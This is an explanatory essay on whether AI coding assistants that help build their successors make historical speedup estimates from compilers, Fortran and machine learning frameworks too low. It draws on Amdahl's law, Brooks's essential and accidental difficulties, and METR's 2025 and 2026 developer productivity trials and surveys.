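# AI coding tools that improve with the models they help build, and what this does to historical speedup estimates

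## Why AI coding assistants may not follow the pattern of earlier tools

An AI coding assistant is a language model, with its surrounding software, that writes, runs or reviews code for a person or on its own. AI companies now use these assistants to build their next models, which then power better assistants. Forecasters of AI progress want to know how much this speeds up the work, but they usually have to start from a speedup already measured with an older programming tool or an earlier assistant.

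A snapshot estimate, which is a speedup measured with one version of a tool at one date, can understate later gains if the tool keeps improving. Suppose programmers in a 2025 trial work 1.2 times as fast with an AI assistant as without it (the numbers here are invented). A forecaster who applies 1.2 to the next three years expects 3.6 years' worth of programming from them. A colleague who uses the gain from a past machine learning framework gets a similar figure. Both assume that the tool stays as it was when measured. Suppose instead that newer versions almost entirely replace the original by the third year, and that the gain doubles each year. The speedup then goes from 1.2 to 1.4 to 1.8, and programmers do 4.4 years' worth of work in the three years.

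### The tools, and the work they speed up

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can execute. A machine learning framework, such as PyTorch, is a library of ready-made parts for building and training neural networks, which saves researchers from rewriting the underlying mathematics for every project. Both improve when people work on them, which has mostly been slow. An AI coding assistant can also improve suddenly, when its maker swaps in a new model. GitHub Copilot was the first widely used assistant of this kind. According to GitHub's account, quoted in Willison (2024), it started on Codex, a version of GPT-3 tuned for code. Its chat feature arrived in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4, and GitHub has since changed the underlying model several more times. Studies of Copilot from 2022 and 2024 therefore examined largely different tools under the same name.

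To build a new model, engineers write the code and set up the machines, staff gather and clean data, and researchers run experiments, which often means training many trial models to learn which changes help. The team then does the final training run, tests the model, and uses the results to decide what to try next. Most of the computing power goes to experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computation in 2024 on final training runs.

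A task speedup (how many times faster a given piece of work goes with the tool) differs from research acceleration (how many times faster AI progress as a whole goes because of it). Suppose that coding takes up 30 of the 100 days needed to build a new model, that the steps happen one after another, and that an assistant makes the coding four times faster. The project now takes 77.5 days, so a task speedup of 4 gives a research acceleration of about 1.3. Even if the assistant wrote code instantly, the project would still take 70 days, an acceleration of 1.43. The steps that have not sped up limit the overall acceleration, a rule computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

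Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing around four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Neither number measures how much faster research progressed. Human review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew, an instance of Amdahl's law. Treating "8x" as the pace of AI progress would greatly overestimate it, regardless of how the tool changed later.

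Unlike compilers, however, assistants can raise the ceiling by taking on more of the project. A compiler only translates code. Anthropic describes assistants that produced short snippets in 2023, edited whole files by 2025, and now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents (models that act on their own with software tools). If the assistant in the example above also took on data cleaning and running experiments, and so sped up 60 of the 100 days of work, research acceleration would rise from 1.3 to 1.8 even if the task speedup stayed fourfold.

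### Measuring whether a model has improved

Two measures of ability come up constantly in this literature. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Single benchmarks wear out quickly, because the best models soon answer nearly everything. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by fitting one equation to many test results at once:

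$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because the benchmarks overlap, the fit can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI then rescales capability so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and only differences between these scores are meaningful.

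The other measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete at a stated success rate, such as 50%. At that rate, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure by timing people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks. It put models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time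 horizon.

Both measures are rough. METR (2026) put the historical error on a time horizon at a factor of about two in either direction, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. A single ECI score also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected from their overall score on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, and worse on a test with images. An assistant can therefore be better at coding than its ECI suggests. Neither measure shows speedup, meaning how much sooner a team finishes its work.

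### Three ways for a snapshot estimate to be too low

A speedup estimate made at one point in time may be too low because the tools have improved since then. According to METR measurements cited by Anthropic, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person twelve hours. A trial of the older model is therefore a poor guide to the newer one. Forecasters can repeat the trial with the current tool to correct the estimate, without having to predict future progress.

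Repeating the trial does not show how much the tool will speed up work in the coming years, though, because the tool may keep improving as its makers put more computation and staff into it. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year and that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two to three times a year between 2023 and 2025. A company that trains its next model with more computation can expect a more capable model even if people write all the code by hand.

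AI coding assistants may also differ from earlier tools because they help to build their own, more capable successors. Cunningham and colleagues trace this feedback loop through algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Better algorithms yield a more capable model from the same computation, and that model helps researchers find still better algorithms. The size of the effect depends on the strength of each link, and the economists multiply these strengths together.

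If a company banned AI assistants while building its next model, but kept its budget, headcount and chips as planned, the new model would still be better than the last one. It would arrive later or be somewhat weaker than it would have been with the assistants' help, and only that delay or shortfall is due to feedback. Customers who compare one release with the next see the combined effect of feedback and growing resources, so a steep rise in ability doesn't prove that assistants are making better assistants.

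The forecaster's speedup estimate of 1.2 would be wrong even if the assistants did not help build better models, because it is old and growing resources have improved the assistants since. This feedback matters more if the supply of chips and staff stops growing. Progress in the assistants would then slow without feedback, but could continue or even speed up if the feedback were strong enough.

### The forum debate about Copilot and compilers

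People argued about this before there was much to measure. *The Codex Skeptic FAQ*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that code models already made the engineers who build such models slightly more productive. A commenter objected that better nootropics (drugs meant to sharpen thinking) would do the same. The commenter added that huge productivity gains from OpenAI's Codex would suggest that full automation of coding was near, but mostly because they would show how far Codex could still improve, and much less because OpenAI's own programmers would work faster.

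The same author returned to the subject in 2022 with *Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines*. "Timelines" are forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. Suppose that version N of Copilot correctly completes 1% of the lines a developer writes. Developers become about 1% more productive, so they build version N+1 about 1.01 times as fast. Version N+1 then completes 2% of lines, and so on.

The argument fails at the jump from 1% to 2%. Developers who work 1% faster on a one-year project finish three or four days early, which is a reason to expect version N+1 a few days sooner. This doesn't explain why the new version would double the number of completed lines, and most of that gain would have to come from another source.

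One commenter attacked the same step from the side of cost. The example works only if version N+1 takes less than 1.01 times as much development as version N, whereas in most programming each further gain costs more effort than the last. The author answered that a more useful tool attracts more users, whose behaviour gives the model more data to learn from; that models keep improving with scale, so that developers spend most of their time on infrastructure, data and training; and that impressive results draw more people into public research. (The point about scale is generous. In the usual scaling laws, each further cut in a model's error takes a multiple of the computation.)

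When asked why these arguments did not apply to compilers, the author replied that compilers do not learn from data and that nobody can improve them just by adding computing power. Publicity and investment might help compilers in principle, but compilers attract less of both.

This is a good reason to expect assistants to improve faster than compilers did. It is a weak argument that the tools help build their successors, because computing power and investment come from outside. User data does form a feedback loop, but it works through the number of customers. Compilers also help build their successors, since programmers commonly compile the new version with the old one. A compiler cannot suggest changes to its own design, though, and the Copilot of 2022, which the author called "pretty rudimentary", could do little more.

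Another commenter agreed that Copilot sped up AI work but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that humans remain the slow part of the combined system, which by Amdahl's law suggests a gradual takeoff (the transition to far more capable AI). They added that if a system well below human level can already help, there is less reason to believe in a sharp threshold beyond which AI suddenly improves itself. Someone replied that the threshold might be at a higher level of capability.

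The author also thought code models might soon stall. GitHub held only about 50 billion tokens (word fragments) of distinct Python code, while GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Errors also accumulated, so longer programs failed exponentially more often. This second problem has since become less serious. The post suggested a possible solution, writing bad code and fixing it until it works, and agents that run their own code now do roughly that.

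### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Researchers at METR list at least three uses of the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Some people, such as Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. By that definition, it began years ago, and compilers arguably had a mild form of it. Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. In *When AI builds itself*, written for Anthropic, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use it to mean a system designing and developing its own successor with no human involvement, which they say has not happened yet.

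In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Lambert sets three conditions for recursive self-improvement. The loop must be closed, each model must bring a bigger improvement than the one before, and the process must not lose efficiency as it runs. He accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but expects friction to break all three conditions. Clark uses the term in two senses, both quoted in Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026): a "maximalist" one, in which an AI designs its successor on its own, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies begins to compound. A claim that recursive self-improvement has started is therefore of little use to a forecaster unless its author says which version they mean.

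Cunningham and colleagues drop the term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can speed up AI progress without growth in staff, training computation or other outside inputs. Their rough calculation suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough for this, though it appears to be strengthening. Full automation would not guarantee it either. In the economists' models, a company could automate all of its research and still see progress slow if each improvement were enough harder to find than the last. The mathematician I. J. Good, by contrast, wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

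## How fast earlier programming tools improved

Forecasters often use compilers as a historical baseline for AI coding assistants, because programmers have used compilers since the 1950s and some early users kept records. The figures are easy to misread because some measure task speedup, which is how much sooner a programmer finished a piece of work, while others measure how fast the finished program ran, from which a forecaster can learn little about programmers.

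### What Fortran saved programmers

Before 1954 almost all programmers wrote in machine language or assembly language, which spell out a computer's instructions one at a time. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, puts programming and debugging this way at up to three quarters of the cost of operating a computer. He led the IBM team that built Fortran, a language in which a scientist could write something close to an algebraic formula and leave the machine instructions to a compiler. IBM distributed Fortran in April 1957.

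The Fortran team had expected to cut coding and debugging to less than a fifth of the earlier effort, and its first published evidence was a single job. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes a programmer who wrote 47 Fortran statements in four hours, and the compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging. With eight-hour days, that is a task speedup of about six. He had also spent a day on a Fortran course, and including that day reduces the speedup on this first job to about two. The team warned that one case, chosen by the makers of a system, is seldom a good measure of its usefulness.

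The case looks flattering because it yielded about 21 machine instructions per statement, whereas a year later *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) gave an average of 7. That average leaves out library subroutines, so the two ratios may not be strictly comparable. The 1958 report also has better evidence on cost. The Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract, kept careful records for many jobs. A debugged instruction cost it about a quarter as much with Fortran as with assembly language. Users also often finished their programming in a tenth of the elapsed time.

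So the same tool cut cost by a factor of 4 and time in days by a factor of 10, but both gains are smaller when measured over the whole job. According to Backus, programming and debugging by the old method made up half to three quarters of the total cost of solving a problem. By Amdahl's law, cutting that part to a quarter of its former cost makes the whole job only 1.6 to 2.3 times cheaper.

Ryckman, in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, reported similar gains at General Motors' research laboratories, where programming and coding effort fell by a factor of 5 to 10, excluding the time people spent formulating and analysing the problem. The overall cost of a typical programming assignment, including computer time, fell by a factor of 2.5.

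Most of the productivity gain from high-level languages (those further from the machine's own instructions, like Fortran) probably came from each statement doing more, and little came from programmers writing statements faster. The *Notes and References* to *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's book on managing software projects, cite a report that programmers produced a constant 2,400 statements a year in assembler, Fortran and Cobol. They also cite a threefold productivity gain from high-level languages, though the gain varied widely. If programmers write the same number of statements in any language, switching to a new language raises their output only once. To raise it again, someone has to design a language in which each statement does even more.

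### Proebsting's law and the speed of compiled programs

In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed that compiler advances double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, or about 4% a year. He argued from the difference in a program's speed with the compiler's optimisations (its efforts to produce faster code) switched on and off. If the optimised version runs four times as fast, and researchers had worked on optimisation for about 36 years by then, their work had doubled program speed twice in that time, or once every 18 years.

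In *On Proebsting's Law*, Scott (2001) ran a standard set of benchmark programs with compiler optimisation on and off. Optimisation made ordinary programs 3.3 times faster on average and scientific ones 8.1 times faster. Spread over 45 years of research, that is a little under 3% and 5% a year, while hardware was improving by about 60% a year. The method may understate progress somewhat, because one of the compilers still did some optimising with the setting off. The annual averages also don't show when the gains came. Backus writes that no compiler matched the first Fortran compiler's handling of loops and arrays until the middle and late 1960s. If a good part of the progress came at the start, the later rate was lower than the average.

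*On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post with the same title as Scott's report, compares versions of LLVM, a widely used compiler system, from 2010 and 2020. The newer version mostly produced code that ran 10–20% faster, but took about twice as long to compile it. The post suggests rewording the law to a doubling every 50 years. The experiment took an evening and tested a single library that its developers had already tuned by hand, which left the compiler less to improve. *Moore's Law of Code Optimization* (2015) relays another objection, that some optimisations eventually move into the hardware and are no longer counted as compiler improvements.

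These figures measure how fast programs run, and a program that will run 15% faster takes no less time to write. Machine learning is a partial exception, since faster code lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Proebsting concluded that researchers should perhaps turn from optimisation to programmer productivity.

*Yannis's Law* proposes that programmer productivity doubles every six years, or grows about 12% a year. Its author had programmed for over 15 years and was convinced that modern tools would let him redo a competent programmer's work from 15 years earlier in a small fraction of the time. He supports the number with a small indexing program from a 1972 paper and says he means to provoke, not to predict. Depending on which "law" a forecaster picks, older tools improved by 1.4%, 4% or 12% a year. Only the 12% figure is about programmer productivity, and it has the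 weakest support.

### Why Brooks expected no tenfold gain

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) gave the best-known argument against expecting too much from any one tool. He divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties lie in specifying, designing and testing a large structure of interlocking concepts. Accidental difficulties come from the tools of the day, such as awkward languages, slow machines and long waits for results.

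Suppose that accidental difficulties take up a share $a$ of the work. By Amdahl's law, a perfect tool that removes all of them, and does nothing else, speeds up the work by

$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

A tenfold gain therefore requires $a$ to be at least 0.9. Brooks doubted that it was anywhere near that high by 1986. Most observers thought high-level languages had already raised productivity at least fivefold. Brooks argued that they did this by removing accidental difficulties, so those difficulties must have taken up at least 80% of the work when programmers used machine code. By 1986 most of them were gone. If accidental difficulties made up half of the remaining work, a tool that removed all of them could only double productivity. This is why Brooks thought the biggest gain from high-level languages came from the first move away from machine code.

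Time-sharing let many people use one computer at once and get answers quickly instead of handing in jobs and waiting, so programmers no longer forgot what they had been thinking. This gain was limited, because people don't notice further improvement once the computer responds within about a tenth of a second. Programming environments such as Unix brought another substantial gain by removing a different accidental difficulty, that of using programs together.

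Brooks ruled out a tenfold gain within a decade from any single development, though people sometimes read his claim more broadly. He thought that a sustained effort across many developments should produce a gain that large. Modest gains multiply, so factors of 2, 2.5 and 2 from three different tools would be enough.

Brooks also considered artificial intelligence and expected little from it. He argued that speech recognition, for example, would not help much because the hard part of building software is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". This is true of a tool that records decisions people have already made. An AI coding assistant that proposes a design or finds a contradiction in a specification works on the essential difficulties, so a ceiling calculated from accidental difficulties alone does not apply to it. Those essential difficulties are still hard for the assistant,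 because much of a program's complexity, as Brooks pointed out, comes from arbitrary rules set by other people and institutions, and these cannot be derived from first principles.

### What machine learning frameworks replaced

Machine learning frameworks are a closer precedent than Fortran, since AI researchers are their main users. A neural network learns through small corrections to its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The training program finds the direction of each correction from a derivative, which measures how the network's error changes when that weight changes. Researchers used to work out the derivatives on paper, program them by hand (often with a separate version for graphics chips), and check them against a numerical approximation. They had to redo part of this work when they changed the network's design.

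Frameworks took the job over with automatic differentiation, which breaks a calculation into simple steps with known derivatives. Take a "network" with one weight $w$, which multiplies an input $x$ and should come out at a target $t$. Its error is $(wx-t)^2$. With $w=3$, $x=2$ and $t=5$, the computer goes forward through the steps:

- $a = wx = 6$
- $b = a - t = 1$
- error $= b^2 = 1$

Then it works backward. The error changes by $2b=2$ for each unit of $b$, $b$ changes by 1 for each unit of $a$, and $a$ changes by $x=2$ for each unit of $w$. Multiplying these rates gives 4, so a slightly larger weight would raise the error, and training should reduce the weight. The same procedure works for billions of weights, and the researcher writes only the forward part.

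Researchers using Theano, from the University of Montreal, described a calculation symbolically, and the tool then produced the derivatives and fast code for ordinary processors or graphics chips. Google's TensorFlow, released in 2015, could spread such calculations over many machines. PyTorch, which Facebook released in 2017, records the steps while ordinary Python code runs, so researchers can debug a network much as they would any other program.

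Frameworks such as Theano and PyTorch must have saved researchers a great deal of tedious work, but the papers that introduced them mostly didn't measure how much. Bergstra, Breuleux and colleagues (2010) reported that common machine learning programs ran 1.6 to 7.5 times as fast in Theano as in the alternatives on ordinary processors, and 6.5 to 44 times as fast on graphics chips. Paszke, Gross and colleagues (2019) compared PyTorch's running speed with that of other frameworks and counted how often preprints mentioned each one. Neither paper timed researchers building the same network with and without the framework. PyTorch's popularity shows that researchers liked it, but not how much time it saved them.

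If a forecaster can estimate how much of researchers' time went on derivatives and the code for them, Amdahl's law gives an upper limit on the time saved. This limit covers only the projects they would have done anyway. A researcher with a framework can also try a dozen designs that nobody would have bothered to differentiate by hand, and a before-and-after comparison of the same task misses those.

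### Older tools that helped build their successors

Compilers already had a mild form of feedback, since programmers use the old version to compile the new one. Backus credits Corrado Böhm with the first description of a compiler in its own language, in 1954. It sounds circular, but programmers can do it in four steps:

1. They write a simple compiler for the new language in an existing one, such as assembly language.
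2. They write a better compiler in the new language itself.
3. They run the simple compiler on the text of the better one. This gives them a working copy of the better compiler. It produces good code but runs slowly, because the simple compiler translated it clumsily.
4. They run this slow copy on the same text again. The resulting copy does the same job faster, because this time a good compiler has done the translating.

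Compiling the compiler with itself once more produces an identical copy, which is a useful check that nothing has gone wrong. The feedback also stops there. If a new optimisation makes every compiled program 10% faster, recompiling the compiler makes it about 10% faster too. Developers who spend 5% of their working time waiting for it would save about 0.5% of their time, and any further gain would need another optimisation. Extra optimisations also take time to run. In the LLVM comparison above, the newer version took twice as long to produce optimised builds, so developers who relied on it would have waited longer, despite a decade of compiler improvements.

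Backus described a wider loop in 1958, at a symposium on the "mechanisation of thought processes". He expected progress on machine "thinking" to lead to compilers that could handle briefer requests and produce better programs. Compilers would in turn let researchers write the large experimental programs needed for work on machine thinking. His example was a program to prove theorems in geometry, which would come to about 16,000 machine instructions. The researchers expected to generate these from between 3,000 and 4,800 Fortran statements. Some people writing programs of this kind felt it would be virtually impossible to do so in machine code. Compilers helped AI research almost from the start, but AI gave programmers only slight help for decades.

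Chip-design software is part of a stronger loop. It runs on computers that contain earlier chips, so faster chips make it run faster, which helps engineers design the next chips. Early designers drew much of the layout by hand. Nobody could lay out billions of transistors that way, so engineers now depend on software. They use a specialised language to describe what the chip should do. One program turns the description into logic gates, another places the gates and wires them together, and others simulate the chip to find mistakes before manufacturing.

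But the new chip is also harder to design than the old one. If processors become twice as fast and the next design has twice as many transistors, software whose work grows in proportion to the number of transistors takes as long as before. If the work grows faster than that, the software takes longer, even though the engineers' tools have improved.

### The research staff behind Moore's law

Transistor counts have doubled about every two years for more than 50 years, a trend known as Moore's law (Our World in Data). A chart of this growth doesn't show the research behind it, so the growth can look self-sustaining. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) examines how much research it took.

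"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up the research spending of chip companies and their equipment suppliers, then divides it by the wage of a highly skilled worker. The resulting "effective" number of researchers, which adjusts for rising pay, grew about 18-fold between the early 1970s and 2014, while transistor density kept growing at about 35% a year. By 2014, each effective researcher therefore contributed about one eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in the early 1970s, a fall of nearly 7% a year. At that pace, the industry had to double its research effort roughly every ten years to keep Moore's law going.

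The result depends on treating percentage growth as the output of research. A researcher in 2014 achieved far more than one in 1971 if output is measured by the number of transistors added to a chip. Percentage growth is still the right measure for a forecaster who wants to know whether progress will speed up, because a constant percentage means a constant doubling time.

Without better design software, the industry would presumably have needed even more than the 18-fold increase in people, or progress would have slowed. The figures cannot show how many more people it would have needed. Chip companies also treated the two-year doubling as a target and planned their spending around it, so better tools might have led to slower hiring instead of faster chips. Such feedback can therefore be useful without making progress accelerate, if the next improvement gets harder to find quickly enough.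 Later work on AI also compares research effort with results to estimate how strong the feedback is.

### What is new about AI assistants

AI coding assistants and older programming tools both help to build their successors, though to different degrees. Compilers also improved over time, but far more slowly than AI assistants have.

An AI coding assistant differs in kind from a compiler because it can help invent the next improvement, even if most of its ideas are poor. Compilers left that work entirely to people, though the boundary is a little blurred. Backus recalls that the first Fortran compiler often astonished his team by rearranging code in ways they would not have thought of as programmers. Chip-design software similarly finds layouts that no engineer would draw. But people wrote the rules that these programs followed. An AI coding assistant can propose a change to a training algorithm,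 write the code, run a small experiment and report whether the change helped.

Assistants also keep taking on more kinds of work, whereas a newer compiler saves programmers little further work once they have switched to a high-level language. In Brooks's formula, a tool that removes 80% of the work gives a fivefold speedup, and one that removes 90% gives a tenfold speedup. The last few tasks therefore add the most to the speedup, but a measurement based on the tasks an assistant could do last year leaves them out.

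### Gains that came after the first measurements

Early speedup figures for older tools may also have been too low, although predictions made before the tools existed were often too high. In 1954 the Fortran team wrote that its system should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", which Backus later called hopelessly optimistic. But once programmers had Fortran, much of its value took time to appear.

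Before Fortran II came out in 1958, General Motors usually found it too expensive to compile, test and recompile programs of more than 300 to 400 statements. Fortran II largely removed this limit by letting programmers split a program into pieces and compile each one separately, so that correcting one piece no longer meant translating everything again. *The empire that its creator repudiated* (2026), a history of Fortran, argues that the shared libraries of scientific subroutines depended on separate compilation. It let scientists pass on a routine as its own file, which colleagues elsewhere could compile and use, instead of having to pass on the whole program around it.

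Working habits changed too. The first Fortran compiler took over the entire machine, and each session required a programmer to spend 10 or 15 minutes at the console. Within a month, General Motors had it running under an operating system that ran jobs one after another. The company also trained engineers outside its small group of full-time programmers to write their own programs. Ryckman estimated that the computer workload grew at least three times as fast as it would have with only the internal programmers working in assembly language.

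A 1957 trial that timed professional programmers on small jobs would have missed nearly all of this. General Motors could not have corrected the result later by repeating the comparison. According to Ryckman, the measured savings became less meaningful because people used Fortran to write larger and more complex programs, which had no hand-coded versions to compare them with.

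## How quickly a measured speedup goes out of date

METR tried to repeat a trial of AI coding assistants and within a year ran into much the same problem that General Motors had with Fortran. Its results are still a good starting point for correcting an old speedup estimate, partly because METR explains their flaws in detail.

### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial that ran between February and June 2025. METR paid sixteen experienced programmers $150 an hour to do real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, in open-source projects they already worked on. The programmers listed the tasks themselves and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was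 allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. METR measured the effect of AI as

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

so that −50% would mean tasks take half as long with AI. The result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. In other words, the programmers were slower with AI, and the task speedup was 1/1.19, or 0.84. (The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts, and METR corrected for this.)

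The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts, who made their forecasts from a detailed description of the trial, were even further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%.

The people and the projects likely contributed to the slowdown. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and AI slowed people down more on tasks they knew well. The assistants likely contributed too. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. A better model can make fewer mistakes without changing how well experts know their own projects.

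Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up developers in the same setting. They had preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working on its own, could often write the core of a solution for these projects, though it typically left out documentation or important tests. Anyone who quoted their 19% slowdown in 2026 was therefore using a figure they had warned might go out of date.

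### METR's follow-up with newer tools

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 were new and worked on a wider mix of projects, some of them smaller and less mature. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results in February, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

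At face value, the returning developers' task speedup rose from 0.84 to 1.22 (1/0.82). METR advises against reading the figures this way and calls them only very weak evidence for the size of the change. Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR is more concerned about the developers and tasks missing from the data.

By late 2025, a growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part in METR's study. They were probably the ones who expected the most from AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

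Leaving out a few such tasks can greatly lower the measured speedup. Suppose a developer has four tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI and twenty without. Together they take 28 hours by hand and 10 with AI, a speedup of 2.8. If the developer keeps the last task out of the experiment, the measured speedup is 1. Missing developers also lower the estimate. METR had reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably lowered the estimate further by making it easier to decline.

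Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people gave up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI came out too short, and the measured speedup was again too low. The effect of running several agents at once is harder to guess. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was busy, and then found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. AI looks slower if they count the whole wait than if they count only the minutes they spent on the task. A few also reported that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote.

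METR thinks its figures are probably a lower bound. It thinks AI likely helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't tell how much more. The error may be limited, since only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing.

METR released the data, and a blogger has made a rough attempt to estimate the error. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) finds a 6% saving over the whole dataset. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumes that half of the tasks and developers are missing and that these resemble those at the top of the observed range, which raises the estimate to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a high speedup, but the estimate could still be too low, because a task that takes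 two hours instead of twenty is far outside the observed range.

### What people say about their own speedup

Surveys avoid this problem because they don't require anyone to give up AI. But the 2025 trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI (speed), and how much more their work was worth, to them or their team, because they had AI (value). The median answer for speed was 3x. The medians for value were between 1.4x and 2x, depending on how METR worded the question.

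METR gives an example of how a speedup can exceed the increase in the value of the work. Suppose that someone spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and the other 36 hours of work go no faster than before. Without AI, the same output would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the speedup is 3.9x. But this person would never have spent 120 hours on the website, and it may be worth very little. Epoch AI warns that the time saved also overstates the productivity gain in its estimates of how much work went into OpenAI's Codex, because some of the code would have taken too much work to be worth writing without AI.

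Estimates from records of people's work have this weakness too. METR (2026) tried a method in which a language model reads transcripts of coding sessions and estimates how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. For seven METR staff in January 2026, the method estimated time savings of 1.5x to 13x on the tasks they did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researcher who built the method considers this a soft upper limit and believes the true gain is substantially lower.

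The survey is more useful for measuring growth. METR asked respondents the same question about value for three dates. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3x for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. Someone who overstates the gain by the same proportion every year still gets the growth right, because the overstatement cancels when one year's figure is divided by another's.

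The overstatement could be large. Developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had cut their time to 80% of what it would have been, when it had risen to 119%, so they overstated the speedup by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents were off by as much, their 2x for March 2026 was about 1.3x. This is close to the 1.22x for METR's returning developers, although the two groups were different and estimated different things. The overstatement may also have changed over time. Respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, and people who are impressed by today's tools may remember the old ones as worse than they were.

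Another reason to be careful is that only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who know about the gap between perceived and measured gains, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect published work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

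Anthropic's staff polls cover a narrower group, the people who build the models. In the March 2026 poll, which produced the median of around 4x for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects staff would have worked on anyway. This should rule out cases like the website. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys still think of the tasks they do now, including those they took on because AI had made them easy. Anthropic conceded that many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or what the question meant. In its system card (the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that a 4x gain in individual productivity made overall progress less than twice as fast, since researchers still need computing power to test their ideas.

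METR examined a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release, and Anthropic published the findings in that model's system card. METR suspected that staff's 4x estimate was too high, but still expected the newer model to help more than Mythos Preview.

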